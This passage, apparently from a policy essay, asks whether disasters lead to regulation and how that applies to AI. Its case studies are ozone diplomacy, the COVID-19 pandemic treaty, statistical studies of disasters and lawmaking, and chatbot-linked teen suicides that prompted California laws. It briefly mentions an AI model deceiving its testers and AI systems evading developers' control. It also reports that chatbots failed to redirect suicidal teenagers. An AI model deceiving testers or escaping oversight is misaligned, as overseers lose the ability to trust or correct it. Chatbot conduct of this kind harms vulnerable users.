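The United States nevertheless banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries did the same. The Option Space states that the chemical industry successfully lobbied against regulation for ten years, until the discovery of the ozone hole, but the spray can bans show that this success was only partial. The US ban came within four years of a scientific hypothesis, without a disaster, a victim or even a measured change in the atmosphere. This is strong evidence against the claim that abstract dangers never lead to action.

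The ban was also easy because manufacturers could use other propellants or pumps, and many consumers had already stopped buying aerosols. Companies still had no cheap replacement for CFCs in refrigerators or for cleaning electronics, and the lobbying worked better there. Scientists' estimates of the likely ozone loss fell in the early 1980s, and governments became less interested.

Countries signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer on 22 March 1985. It committed them to cooperate on research but did not limit CFCs, because the United States and its allies in the talks could not agree with the European Community on what kind of limit to set. The countries agreed to keep negotiating and to aim for a protocol with controls by 1987.

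Eight weeks later, on 16 May, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40% in the Antarctic spring. No model had predicted such a large loss. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned the cut into a ban. Every country has now ratified the treaty, and The Option Space reports that the world has phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

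### How much the ozone hole caused

Governments had begun to act before the discovery of the hole was published. The American ban came seven years before the discovery. Governments had also agreed to the Vienna Convention, and planned to have a protocol by 1987, before the discovery was published. The hole can therefore have affected only what they agreed to in Montreal and what they did afterwards.

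Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, thought the ozone hole had little effect even on the Montreal agreement. In *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), he recalled that the negotiators deliberately left the hole out of their discussions because scientists could not yet explain it. Some blamed CFCs, while others thought winds or the solar cycle might be responsible. Aircraft flying from southern Chile collected the decisive measurements in August and September 1987, and scientists announced the results two weeks after the signing. By Benedick's account, governments acted on the older, less dramatic forecast that the ozone layer would gradually thin worldwide.

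Karen Litfin, a political scientist, disagreed in *Ozone Discourses* (1994). She argued that although the delegates officially ignored the hole, it changed the mood of the talks by making a precautionary cut seem sensible. The Option Space also treats the hole as the event that made the problem urgent. One reason to believe this is that governments failed to agree on any limit in March 1985 but agreed to a 50% cut just 30 months later, so something must have changed their minds.

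Other things changed besides the ozone hole. An environmental group had sued the US government to make it regulate CFCs, and American companies feared they would face strict rules at home while European competitors faced none. In 1986 the chemical company DuPont, the largest CFC producer, backed an international limit. George Shultz, the US secretary of state, accepted the scientific evidence and pushed for a strong treaty inside an administration that generally disliked regulation. Mostafa Tolba, head of the UN Environment Programme, brokered compromises between governments.

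Benedick knew what the delegates said to one another, but people do not always know what has influenced them. He also had reason to prefer a story in which diplomats weighed the evidence calmly. Litfin's explanation is plausible but hard to test, because an influence that nobody mentioned leaves few records. Judging by the dates, the hole played no part in starting the negotiations, probably helped strengthen the 1987 agreement, and mattered most in the following years. In March 1988, soon after scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the hole, DuPont announced that it would stop making them, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase them out completely.

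### Why people could picture an invisible process

Nobody can see ozone or feel it thinning, but Molina and Rowland's hypothesis reached people as a warning about their health, because less ozone meant more skin cancer. Many people know someone who has had cancer. Before the Montreal talks ended, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that unchecked depletion could cause more than 150 million extra cases of skin cancer among Americans born before 2075, and more than three million deaths. Someone who thinks that scale matters could therefore argue that expected deaths persuaded people, even though there was no body count.

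The cause of ozone loss was as easy to picture as the harm. People had a can of hairspray or deodorant in the bathroom, and could help by buying a different one. Few technical risks offer a small step that anyone can take immediately.

After 1985 the public also had a picture of the problem, because NASA turned satellite readings into coloured maps with a dark patch over Antarctica. Newspapers called the patch a hole. The word is inaccurate, since the ozone there is thin rather than absent, but it suggests a hole in a roof that somebody ought to mend. In 1987 newspapers reported that Donald Hodel, the US interior secretary, favoured hats, sunglasses and sunscreen over a treaty. Environmental groups mocked him, and the mockery worked because the public already understood what the ozone layer did.

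Substitutes made it feasible and affordable to act on this concern, and the treaty itself gave companies a reason to finish developing them. In 1986 DuPont was saying that it could produce alternatives in about five years if regulation created a market for them, because they would cost more than CFCs. The Option Space therefore seems to overstate how much was ready when it says that nearly everything needed for action, including profitable alternatives from DuPont, was already in place when scientists discovered the hole. The fund that helps poorer countries to comply, which the paper lists among the treaty's tools, dates from 1990.

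Unlike the ozone hole, a laboratory's report that an AI model has deceived its testers gives readers no illness to fear and no product to stop buying, and specialists still disagree about the remedy. The ozone case suggests that advocates could supply some of what is missing, such as by showing how a deceptive system could harm a person's savings or medical care. But they cannot easily supply a cheap substitute for powerful AI.

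### COVID-19: many deaths and an unfinished treaty

*World Health Statistics 2026* (World Health Organization, 2026) estimates that 22.1 million more people died between 2020 and 2023 than would have died without the pandemic. Governments had reported 7.0 million deaths from COVID-19. The other 15 million include both uncounted COVID-19 deaths and people who died because hospitals were too full to treat them. *Roughly Half the World's Governments Underestimated Covid Deaths by the Millions* (Phelan, 2026) reports that data from 134 countries suggest some governments ignored or concealed more than six million COVID-19 deaths.

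The number of deaths does not explain how much governments did after each outbreak. SARS killed far fewer people than COVID-19, fewer than 800 in 2002 and 2003, but in 2005 countries adopted a revised version of the International Health Regulations, which oblige them to report dangerous outbreaks. The Option Space does not count this as a new treaty, but the regulations are legally binding. WHO's members had asked for a revision in 1995, so this was another case of an event reviving work that was already under way. Ebola killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa from 2014 to 2016 and led to many calls for better preparation, but to no new binding agreement.

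Governments did a great deal to end the COVID-19 pandemic but have done less to prepare for the next one. They paid for COVID-19 vaccines that arrived within a year, and set up a programme called COVAX to share them, though rich countries bought most of the early supply. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending $65 billion to prepare the United States for future pandemics, but Congress provided far less. Countries amended the International Health Regulations in 2024, but the United States rejected the amendments and has since left WHO.

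The most ambitious response to COVID-19 is the WHO Pandemic Agreement. Member states decided in December 2021 to negotiate it and adopted it by consensus on 20 May 2025. They could agree only because they postponed the hardest part, an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the products that companies develop from them. CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* explains that no country can sign or ratify the agreement until WHO's members adopt the annex. Member states missed the May 2026 deadline for the annex and gave themselves another year. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text. According to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026), negotiators reported significant progress and will meet three more times before May 2027.

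KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026), whose headline wrongly calls the treaty signed, describes a dispute between wealthy and poorer countries over pathogen data and vaccines. Wealthy countries want scientists everywhere to have fast, open access to genetic data on new pathogens, which helped to produce the COVID-19 vaccines so quickly. Poorer countries remember sharing data and then waiting for vaccines, so they want a binding promise of products before they share anything. Wealthy countries have accepted that 20% of the vaccines made in a pandemic emergency should go to WHO, but they refuse to make access to data depend on a contract because they say this would slow research.

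James Love, director of the non-profit Knowledge Ecology International, has proposed attaching the conditions to the sale of a product and leaving the data open. Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network, which supports the poorer countries' position, replies that a company could refuse to sign once it had what it needed. The United States is also making deals with individual countries to exchange health aid for pathogen data, which gives those countries less reason to wait for the annex.

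Even a finished annex would mostly govern what happens after a dangerous pathogen has appeared. The agreement is much vaguer about the measures needed to prevent outbreaks, such as stricter rules for laboratories or for the trade in live animals.

### Disputed origin, fatigue and polarisation

The Option Space describes the dispute over the virus's origin as a notable barrier to cooperation. In June 2025, an expert group advising WHO said that the available evidence favoured natural spread from animals. The group could not exclude a laboratory accident, partly because China had not supplied the data it requested. American intelligence agencies disagree with one another. This uncertainty makes it hard to choose preventive measures, since people who blame a laboratory will want different rules from people who blame an animal market. It also turned the subject into a quarrel between the United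 States and China.

The question of where the virus came from does not explain why the annex is stuck. Everyone accepts that a virus caused the pandemic, and a fair way to share vaccines would be useful whatever its origin. Attributing a harm therefore involves at least two questions, what caused it and how that cause arose, and a remedy may depend on the answer to only one of them. After an AI disaster, people might agree that an AI system was responsible but never learn whether a flaw in training or a malicious user caused it to act as it did. They could still support a rule requiring companies to keep records, but rules on training would be harder to justify.

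Fatigue has probably reduced the pressure on governments to compromise, but it did not create their disagreement. People who had lived through two years of restrictions may not have wanted to think about another pandemic, which fits Downs's account of a public that loses interest once it sees what solving a problem would require. Yet the negotiations did not begin until nearly two years after the outbreak, and delegates are still attending them. The dispute over samples also began before COVID-19. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007 because it expected to be unable to afford the resulting vaccines, and countries took until 2011 to agree on a system for influenza alone.

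Polarisation explains more of what happened in the United States. Americans came to disagree along party lines about masks, school closures and vaccines, and by late 2021 more than half of the states had passed laws that restricted the powers of public health officials. Much of the legislation that followed the disaster left governments less able to fight the next pandemic. The harm that many voters remembered was what the government had done to their work and their children's schooling. The strong claim about AI does not account for a similar backlash. If governments reacted to an AI attack by shutting down services that people rely on, the public could turn against regulators.

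The United States has taken no part in the recent talks and the agreement is still unfinished, so American polarisation cannot be the whole explanation either. One expert told CIDRAP that the American absence might even help the other countries agree. Conflicting interests explain the stalled annex better than a failure to take the danger seriously, because both sides say they want a system but each fears paying for it.

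### Comparing the three

| | Three Mile Island | Ozone depletion | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scale** | No immediate deaths; about 144,000 people left their homes | No identifiable deaths by 1987; forecasts of millions | About 22 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023 |
| **Abstraction** | Invisible radiation, but a named plant and a visible flight from it | Invisible chemistry, which skin cancer, spray cans and satellite maps made easier to picture | The last pandemic was concrete to everyone; the next one is abstract |
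| **Attribution** | Clear within days | Plausible from 1974; scientists confirmed the cause of the hole just after the 1987 signing | The virus was clear; its origin is disputed |
| **Available remedy** | Better training and emergency plans, and a regulator with the power to require them | Cheap for spray cans in 1978; feasible for other uses by 1987 | Vaccines, but no agreed way to share them and no agreed way to prevent an outbreak |
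| **Response** | Binding NRC rules and a new inspection body; no treaty | American aerosol ban in 1978; Montreal Protocol in 1987 | Amended health regulations in 2024; a treaty adopted in 2025 but not in force |

In these three cases, the scale of the harm is a poor predictor of how the public and politicians responded, though the cases were hand-picked as exceptions. How clearly the harm could be attributed to a cause predicts the response only slightly better. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol while scientists were still arguing about what caused the ozone hole, which suggests that a plausible cause can be enough for governments to act when the remedy is affordable.

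The cases differ most clearly in their remedies. After Three Mile Island, the NRC could make companies it already regulated pay for safety improvements. CFC producers had a new product to sell. Under a pandemic treaty, rich countries and their drug companies are expected to give up part of their vaccine supply when their own voters most want it. A larger death toll does not make them more willing to do so, and may make them less willing, since a government that remembers a terrible pandemic has more reason to keep its vaccines at home.

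COVID-19 also shows that people can live through a disaster and still think of the next one as a remote possibility that experts worry about. With ozone and Three Mile Island, people were worrying about a danger that was still present. Chlorine was still reaching the stratosphere while governments negotiated, and American reactors of the same general type kept running after the accident. An AI incident would probably be more persuasive for the same reason if the model involved, or others like it, stayed in use afterwards.

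## Statistical studies of disasters and the laws that follow them

Economists and political scientists have collected every event of a given type to avoid relying on famous disasters, including hundreds of events little known outside the affected area. They then look for a comparison that separates an event's effect from other influences. None of these studies concerns AI, and some measure decisions much easier than passing a law.

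### News coverage and disaster relief

In May 1999, a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people. On the same day, a student wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine massacre. American television news covered the shooting but not the storm. The US ambassador did not declare the storm a disaster, so its victims received no relief from the US government. About a year earlier, when there was less competing news, the evening news covered a storm that killed 250 people in India, and the ambassador declared it a disaster two days after the broadcast.

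*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) used such accidents of timing to test whether news coverage affects what a government does. Eisensee and Strömberg collected data on 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. They recorded whether the main American networks covered each disaster in their evening news and whether the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief, which it did in 19% of cases.

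Disasters that get more news coverage usually get more relief, but this doesn't show that coverage leads to relief, because severe disasters attract more of both. The researchers therefore looked at what else was in the news, such as the Olympic Games, which take up airtime but don't affect how badly an earthquake hurts people in another country. They also measured how many minutes each broadcast spent on its top three items, which reached 16 and a half on the day in 1995 when a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder.

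A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news than one on an ordinary day, and 6 points less likely to receive relief. It had to kill three times as many people to have the same chance of relief, and a disaster at the busiest time for news had to kill about six times as many as one at the quietest time.

For the average disaster, news coverage probably raised the chance of relief by no more than 16 percentage points, since many disasters were almost certain to get help or almost certain not to. For borderline disasters, which made the news only when little else was happening, coverage raised the chance by an estimated 70 points or so, but the standard error was about 25 points, so the true effect could be much smaller.

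Ten times as many deaths also raised the chances of coverage and of relief by about ten percentage points each. But coverage depended very heavily on the type of disaster. The second column of the table below shows how many deaths each type needed to have the same chance of coverage as a volcanic disaster with one death, if the disasters were otherwise alike.

| Type of disaster | Deaths needed for equal coverage | Share that made the news | Share that received US relief |
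|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 1 | 30% | 27% |
| Earthquake | 2 | 33% | 21% |
| Fire | 12 | 14% | 13% |
| Storm | 280 | 14% | 17% |
| Flood | 674 | 9% | 22% |
| Landslide | 882 | 7% | 6% |
| Epidemic | 1,696 | 2% | 12% |
| Drought | 2,395 | 4% | 30% |
| Cold wave | 3,150 | 6% | 1% |
| Food shortage | 38,920 | 3% | 13% |

The paper's introduction mistakenly applies the last figure, rounded to 40,000, to droughts. All the figures in this column are also less precise than they look. After allowing for severity, country and date, volcanoes were 64 points more likely to make the news than food shortages. The model assumes that the chance of coverage rises by about 6 points each time the number of deaths is multiplied by 2.72, the mathematical constant *e*. The number of deaths needed to close the gap is therefore roughly

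exp(0.64 / 0.0605) ≈ 39,000.

The exponential turns small errors into large ones. The data included only 38 food shortages, and moving the estimate for them up or down by one standard error would change 38,920 to about 200,000 or about 7,500. The order of the list is more trustworthy than the numbers. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similar bias in 466 news sources from 123 countries, which gave more attention to earthquakes, accidents and wildfires than to floods and droughts.

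One likely reason is that a drought or famine has few single moments to film. An AI system that slowly worsened medical decisions across a country would also produce few such moments, so it might have to harm far more people than a sudden failure would to attract the same coverage. But disasters can still receive help without much coverage. The United States sent relief to a larger share of droughts than of earthquakes, although television rarely covered droughts.

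Approving relief is also unusually easy. For most of the period, an ambassador who declared a disaster could release up to $25,000 immediately, and hardly anyone had a reason to object. News coverage may be enough to change such a decision, but a law on AI would have opponents with money and lawyers.

### Mass shootings and state gun laws

Gun laws have determined opponents, but American states pass enough of them for researchers to count. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) collected 20,409 gun bills from all fifty states between 1990 and 2014, of which 3,199 became law. They compared the number of bills in a state before and after a mass shooting with the number in other states over the same years. They counted shootings that killed at least four people, at least three of whom had no family or romantic relationship with the killer, and that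 were unconnected to gangs or other crime.

The comparison works only if shootings do not tend to happen where gun laws were about to change anyway. The researchers checked 32 characteristics of the states, including their existing gun laws, and only unemployment predicted a shooting. Higher unemployment went with fewer gun bills, so it could not explain an increase in bills.

Poliquin, Luca and Malhotra estimated that a mass shooting led to about 15% more gun bills in the state in the following year, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Each additional death added about 2.3%. In slides on the study, they count 940 deaths in public mass shootings from 1989 to 2014, compared with 341,112 in ordinary gun homicides. Yet they estimated that one death in a mass shooting had as much effect on the number of bills as about 125 ordinary gun homicides.

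The figure of 125 is unreliable because the researchers could not distinguish the effect of ordinary homicides from zero. In their fullest model, the estimate was 0.011, with a standard error of 0.048, compared with 1.427 for mass shootings. Because the homicide estimate is so close to zero, a small error in it would change the ratio greatly. But even at the top of the 95% confidence interval for ordinary homicides, a death in a mass shooting would have about 14 times the effect (1.427 / 0.105 ≈ 14). Some of the difference may arise because the two kinds of killing tend to have different victims.

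Bills are easy to introduce, and the laws that passed after mass shootings often loosened gun restrictions. The researchers paid coders, who didn't know the purpose of the study, to judge from summaries whether each law tightened or loosened restrictions. In states where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws that loosened restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a mass shooting. Under Democratic control, there was no clear change in either direction. Across all states, shootings had no detectable effect on the number of laws that tightened restrictions.

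The doubling is a small increase in absolute terms, because an average state passed a loosening law only about once every four years. The researchers also had to leave out nearly half of the laws because the coders disagreed about them. The method can't detect a national reaction either, since a shooting that changed laws in every state at once would look the same as a general trend.

Still, the study shows that an incident can strengthen whichever side is already in a position to act. After a shooting, Republican politicians could act on the views they already held about guns. Florida let more teachers carry guns in 2019, a year after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, and one legislator said this would allow "the good guys to stop the bad". Calls for more defensive AI after a cyberattack rest on much the same argument, and a legislature that already favoured rapid AI development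 might respond to an attack by removing rules that slow development.

### Contested votes in Congress

Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, asked whether disasters had changed how individual members of Congress voted. He used 380 House of Representatives votes from 1973 to 2002 that the League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group, had selected as important for the environment. Fifteen were on measures that followed the disasters at Three Mile Island, Bhopal and Chernobyl, the Exxon Valdez oil spill, or the discoveries at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside a chemical dump. Kahn compared each representative's record on these fifteen votes with their record on other environmental measures in the same year.

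After disasters, representatives voted for the environment about 5 percentage points less often on average across the fifteen measures, the opposite of what we would expect if disasters simply made politicians more willing to regulate. They were also about 2 points more likely to miss the vote, perhaps because some wanted to oppose a rule without giving their next opponent something to use against them.

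Kahn's explanation is that committed environmentalists saw a disaster as an opportunity to put forward more ambitious bills, which moderates then voted against. "Environmental disasters polarize the Congress; they're not uniting Congress," he said in his university's announcement, *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007). He could not measure directly how ambitious the bills were, so he compared their sponsors' voting records. Sponsors of post-disaster measures had voted for the environment 73% of the time over their careers, compared with 57% for sponsors of other measures.

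He also warned there that regulation had not declined. The League's list leaves out most near-unanimous votes, so it exaggerates conflict. After the Exxon Valdez spill, the House voted on eight measures in one day, most of them closely contested, and then passed the oil spill bill 375 to 5. Representatives may reject a strict amendment and still support the law. With only fifteen votes and five disasters, one unusual bill could shift the average considerably.

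The five disasters had different effects, and the deadliest did not have the largest. Love Canal was followed by the biggest rise in support for environmental measures and the most new regulation, although there was no agreed count of its victims. After residents complained of cancers and birth defects, Congress created Superfund. Kahn thinks the programme grew because there were so many dumps and because fines could not prevent contamination that had already happened. By contrast, there were few nuclear plants to regulate after Chernobyl. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so by this reasoning a new AI regulator might stay fairly small. However, the argument rests on five cases that Kahn interpreted after the fact.

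### Organised advocates

Birkland's *After Disaster* compares news coverage and congressional testimony following earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Hurricanes strike the United States much more often than destructive earthquakes, but hearings about hurricanes dealt mainly with relief for the places that had been hit. At hearings about earthquakes, witnesses spent more time on how to reduce the damage next time.

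Birkland attributed this to the people who worked on each problem. Seismologists and engineers had organised to push for stronger buildings and more research, and they used each earthquake to argue for both. No comparable group worked on hurricanes. Congress set up a national programme to reduce earthquake losses in 1977 but did not create one for windstorms until 2004. Environmental groups were already prepared to fight the oil industry, so a large spill quickly became an argument about regulation. Nuclear power was harder to compare because the United States had had only one major reactor accident.

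This comparison covers only four types of event, and they differ in many ways. Engineers may have organised around earthquakes because they already knew how to make buildings safer. If so, the available remedy explains both their advocacy and the response to earthquakes.

Advocates can also become better organised between events. During the years that Luca and colleagues studied, groups that wanted stricter gun laws had less than a tenth of the National Rifle Association's membership. Poliquin later told UCLA Anderson Review that he expected these groups, unlike earlier campaigners, to be ready with specific policies after future shootings. If he is right, the study's estimates may not hold for more recent shootings, because the same number of deaths could lead to a different result when advocates are better prepared.

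### What voters reward

Politicians might prepare for disasters if voters rewarded them for it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) examined whether voters do. They matched presidential election results in about 3,100 American counties from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness. Relief included payments to farmers who had lost their crops, while preparedness included flood defences and plans for hurricanes. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings between the parties.

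Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but showed no response to spending on preparedness. The result held whichever election they excluded from the analysis. Spending 1% more on preparedness in the previous two election cycles was associated with roughly 0.1% less damage, which is a good return because disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in future damage. Yet between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

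Voters receive relief cheques soon after a disaster and can easily see who sent them. A flood defence may not bring any benefit until another president is in office, and even then residents cannot see the damage it prevented. A government that prevented an AI disaster would have the same difficulty getting credit.

Campaigning may explain some of the votes that relief spending appears to win. Healy and Malhotra cite other research suggesting that presidents direct disaster money partly for political reasons, and presidents may also campaign harder in the counties that receive it. The $15 estimate is also an average for past projects, so the next project might save less.

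The results give a reason to expect little preparation, but the federal government still spent $195 million a year on it, even though the spending won no detectable votes. Voters may also judge a rule on AI companies differently from federal spending, since most of the rule's cost would not appear in the budget.

### Why change comes in jumps

Many of these findings fit a model from Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner, two American political scientists. In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), they argue that policy behaves somewhat like the Earth's crust, where pressure builds along a fault for years while friction holds the rock in place, and then the rock suddenly slips. In politics, the pressure comes from new information, complaints and incidents, while the friction comes from officials' limited time, rules such as the need for a majority in two chambers, and opposition from people who benefit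 from the existing policy.

A simplified version of the model needs only one equation and a rule:

total pressure = pressure left over from last year + new pressure.

If the total pressure is no greater than the friction, policy stays the same. If it is greater, policy changes by the whole amount and the pressure returns to zero. The table shows five years with the same new pressure under two levels of friction.

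| Year | New pressure | Total if friction is 10 | Change in policy | Total if friction is 4 | Change in policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 11 | 11 | 6 | 6 |

With friction of 10, an incident in the fifth year that adds only 2 produces a change of 11. An incident of the same size in the second year produced no change, and even one three times as large would have brought that year's total only to 9, still below 10. Someone who looked only at the last incident before the law would badly misjudge how large an incident has to be to lead to a law. With friction of 4, the government makes two moderate changes instead of one big one.

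The result also depends on how quickly people forget. If a fifth of the accumulated pressure fades each year, the totals with friction of 10 are 3.0, 4.4, 6.5, 6.2 and 7.0. No law passes, so opponents can win by waiting.

Jones and Baumgartner tested the idea mainly on budgets, which provide many comparable decisions. They divided US federal spending since 1947 into about sixty programmes, adjusted it for inflation and calculated how much each programme changed from one year to the next. If governments responded smoothly to many separate pieces of information, these changes should roughly follow a normal, bell-shaped curve. Far more changes were close to zero, and far more were very large, than such a curve would predict, while moderate changes were rarer. The high-friction columns of the table show the same pattern, with four years of no change and one large jump.

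With other researchers, they later found similar patterns in the budgets of several Western democracies. They also found that the pattern was more extreme for laws and budgets than for elections or congressional hearings. Friction would explain this, because holding a hearing requires much less agreement than passing a law.

The budget data are still indirect evidence because they show the sizes of the changes but not the pressure that came before them. A mix of stable and volatile programmes could also produce a curve with a tall peak and long tails, even if neither group had a threshold. The model is circular unless researchers measure resistance beforehand, for example by counting how many more votes a bill needs to pass.

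### Whether any number works as a threshold

None of these studies supports a fixed number of deaths or dollars above which governments act, but a sudden jump at a particular death toll would be hard to detect in some of them. Eisensee and Strömberg's main model assumes that every tenfold increase in deaths has the same effect, and Luca and colleagues' estimate of 2.3% per death also assumes a smooth curve.

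A footnote to the gun study gives the nearest thing to a threshold. When Luca and colleagues separated shootings by size, those that killed ten or more people did lead to more laws tightening gun restrictions, under both parties. The Parkland shooting, which happened after their data end, fits this result. It killed 17 people, and within a month Florida's Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21, though it armed more teachers a year later.

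But the finding rests on only 11 combinations of a state and a year. Shootings that killed ten or more also received much more television coverage than smaller ones, so the publicity may have mattered more than the number of deaths. A threshold of ten deaths would also be far below the mass deaths that the strong claim requires.

The evidence on relief spending doesn't support a fixed figure any better. In the three years before the 1988 election, the federal government spent 11 cents on relief for each dollar of damage from natural disasters. Before the 2004 election it spent 59 cents. The same amount of damage therefore brought roughly five times as much federal relief as it had 16 years earlier.

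The friction model has a threshold, but it applies to total pressure rather than to the latest event, and it rises or falls as opponents gain or lose strength. A death toll that is followed by a law one year might have had no effect the year before.

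## AI harms to individuals that led to new rules

AI has killed, injured and humiliated people, and lawmakers have cited some of these cases when passing binding rules. Several of these cases involved a single victim. Most of the resulting rules are product rules, which govern the kind of system or use that did the harm, such as chatbots that children talk to. A rule for a general danger would instead cover something many AI systems might do, such as evading their developers' control.

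### The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August.

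Both families had chat logs. Garcia testified at a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing in September 2025 that the chatbot had posed as a romantic partner and a licensed therapist, and that it never told her son to seek help from a human when he mentioned suicide (*Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*). Maria Raine said that a chatbot had "coached" her son, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media*.

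The logs record what the chatbots wrote, which is better evidence than investigators have in many AI incidents. But they can't show what either boy would have done without a chatbot, and suicide usually has several causes. OpenAI denies responsibility, and a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* attributes the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT. Character.AI settled with Garcia and other families in January 2026, but a settlement doesn't establish fault. After the hearing, Character.AI, OpenAI and Meta told NPR (2025) that they were redesigning their chatbots to be safer. OpenAI's legal responsibility was still unresolved as of 1 December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

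Legislators acted before the courts had decided Garcia's lawsuit. Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, a California bill on companion chatbots, three months after she sued. In the California Senate Rules Committee's official analysis of the bill, *SB 243* (2025), Padilla says that the death of a teenager in Florida had made the danger to children evident. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 13 October 2025, about 20 months after Sewell died and a year after the lawsuit made his death widely known.

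SB 243 requires companies to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and to refer users to crisis services. If a company knows a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it is not human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. The bill had passed the state Senate in June, before Adam's parents sued, so his case can't have prompted it, though it may have helped in the final votes. New York had regulated companion chatbots earlier that year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025).

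The California law was weaker than its first supporters had wanted. Late amendments narrowed its duties, exempted some products and removed a requirement for outside audits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, opposed the bill as a vague restriction on speech. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill hours after signing this one. It would have kept chatbots from minors unless companies could ensure that the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or hold sexual conversations.

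Many of the missing provisions came back the next year in Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, 17 months after Adam's death. The sponsors' press release, *A Victory for Children* (Office of Senator Padilla), reports that the bill passed the state Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4. The law requires companies to assess the risks of a companion chatbot before releasing it, submit to independent audits and set up a way to report incidents. Children's accounts must also limit use to two hours a day by default, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*.

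Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, one of the bill's sponsors, had called what happened to Adam "not an edge case; it is a warning", in a statement from the Office of Assemblymember Wicks (2026). She meant that his case was a sign that the same product design could harm other children. OpenAI publicly supported the bill on the day Newsom signed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026), so legislators did not have to overcome opposition from the best-known company involved.

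Experiments have found little or no identifiable-victim effect, so pity for one named boy probably doesn't fully explain these laws. The parents also sued, testified and campaigned for particular bills, which is the work Birkland attributes to organised advocates.

### Unanimous votes without a federal law

At the 2025 hearing, Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, described how families' testimony had affected the Judiciary Committee in earlier debates about children's safety online. He said that "what was an issue far away came close to home" for senators who were parents and grandparents. The committee's most conservative and most liberal members had then voted together.

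The same thing happened with chatbots. In April 2026, the Raines, Garcia and another parent wrote to senators that "this issue is not abstract", according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026). They wanted the GUARD Act, which would ban chatbots from interacting with anyone under 18. OpenAI preferred a rival bill, the CHATBOT Act, which would give parents accounts to control how their children use chatbots. The Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act unanimously, which Fox News' *Mother pushes for online safety after son dies by suicide* credits to the families' testimony.

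Neither bill had become law by September. In August a Senate committee advanced four more proposals on children's safety, some of them about chatbots, but Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that they conflicted with a package the House had already passed. Several senators called the House package "toothless". Both sides accepted that children were at risk but disagreed about how strict the remedy should be.

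States moved faster, but companies helped write some of their laws. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) describes the case of Cynthia Montoya of Colorado, whose 13-year-old daughter, Juliana, died by suicide in November 2023 after using Character.AI. Montoya asked lawmakers to protect other children by law. One lawmaker promised to consult her, then introduced a bill without her input. An anonymous source told NPR that a local non-profit had worked on the bill with Google.

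The Colorado law exempts 12 categories of chatbot, including those inside search engines and those designed mainly for developers. An advocate of stricter rules told NPR that ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini might all be able to claim an exemption. Sean Camacho, a sponsor of the law, replied that it was aimed at intimate relationships between chatbots and children, and that ordinary commercial uses needed protection. The bill was a response to deaths like Juliana's, but her mother thought it would not prevent them.

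Others think legislators are overreacting. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills and warns of a "moral panic" in which lawmakers copy ineffective social media rules. Both complaints could be right, since a hasty legislature can pass a law that burdens small companies while exempting the most popular products.

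Officials can also act without a new law. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes how eight state attorneys general filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Many of the states' claims resembled ones that states had already used against Meta, the owner of Facebook.

### Sexual deepfakes

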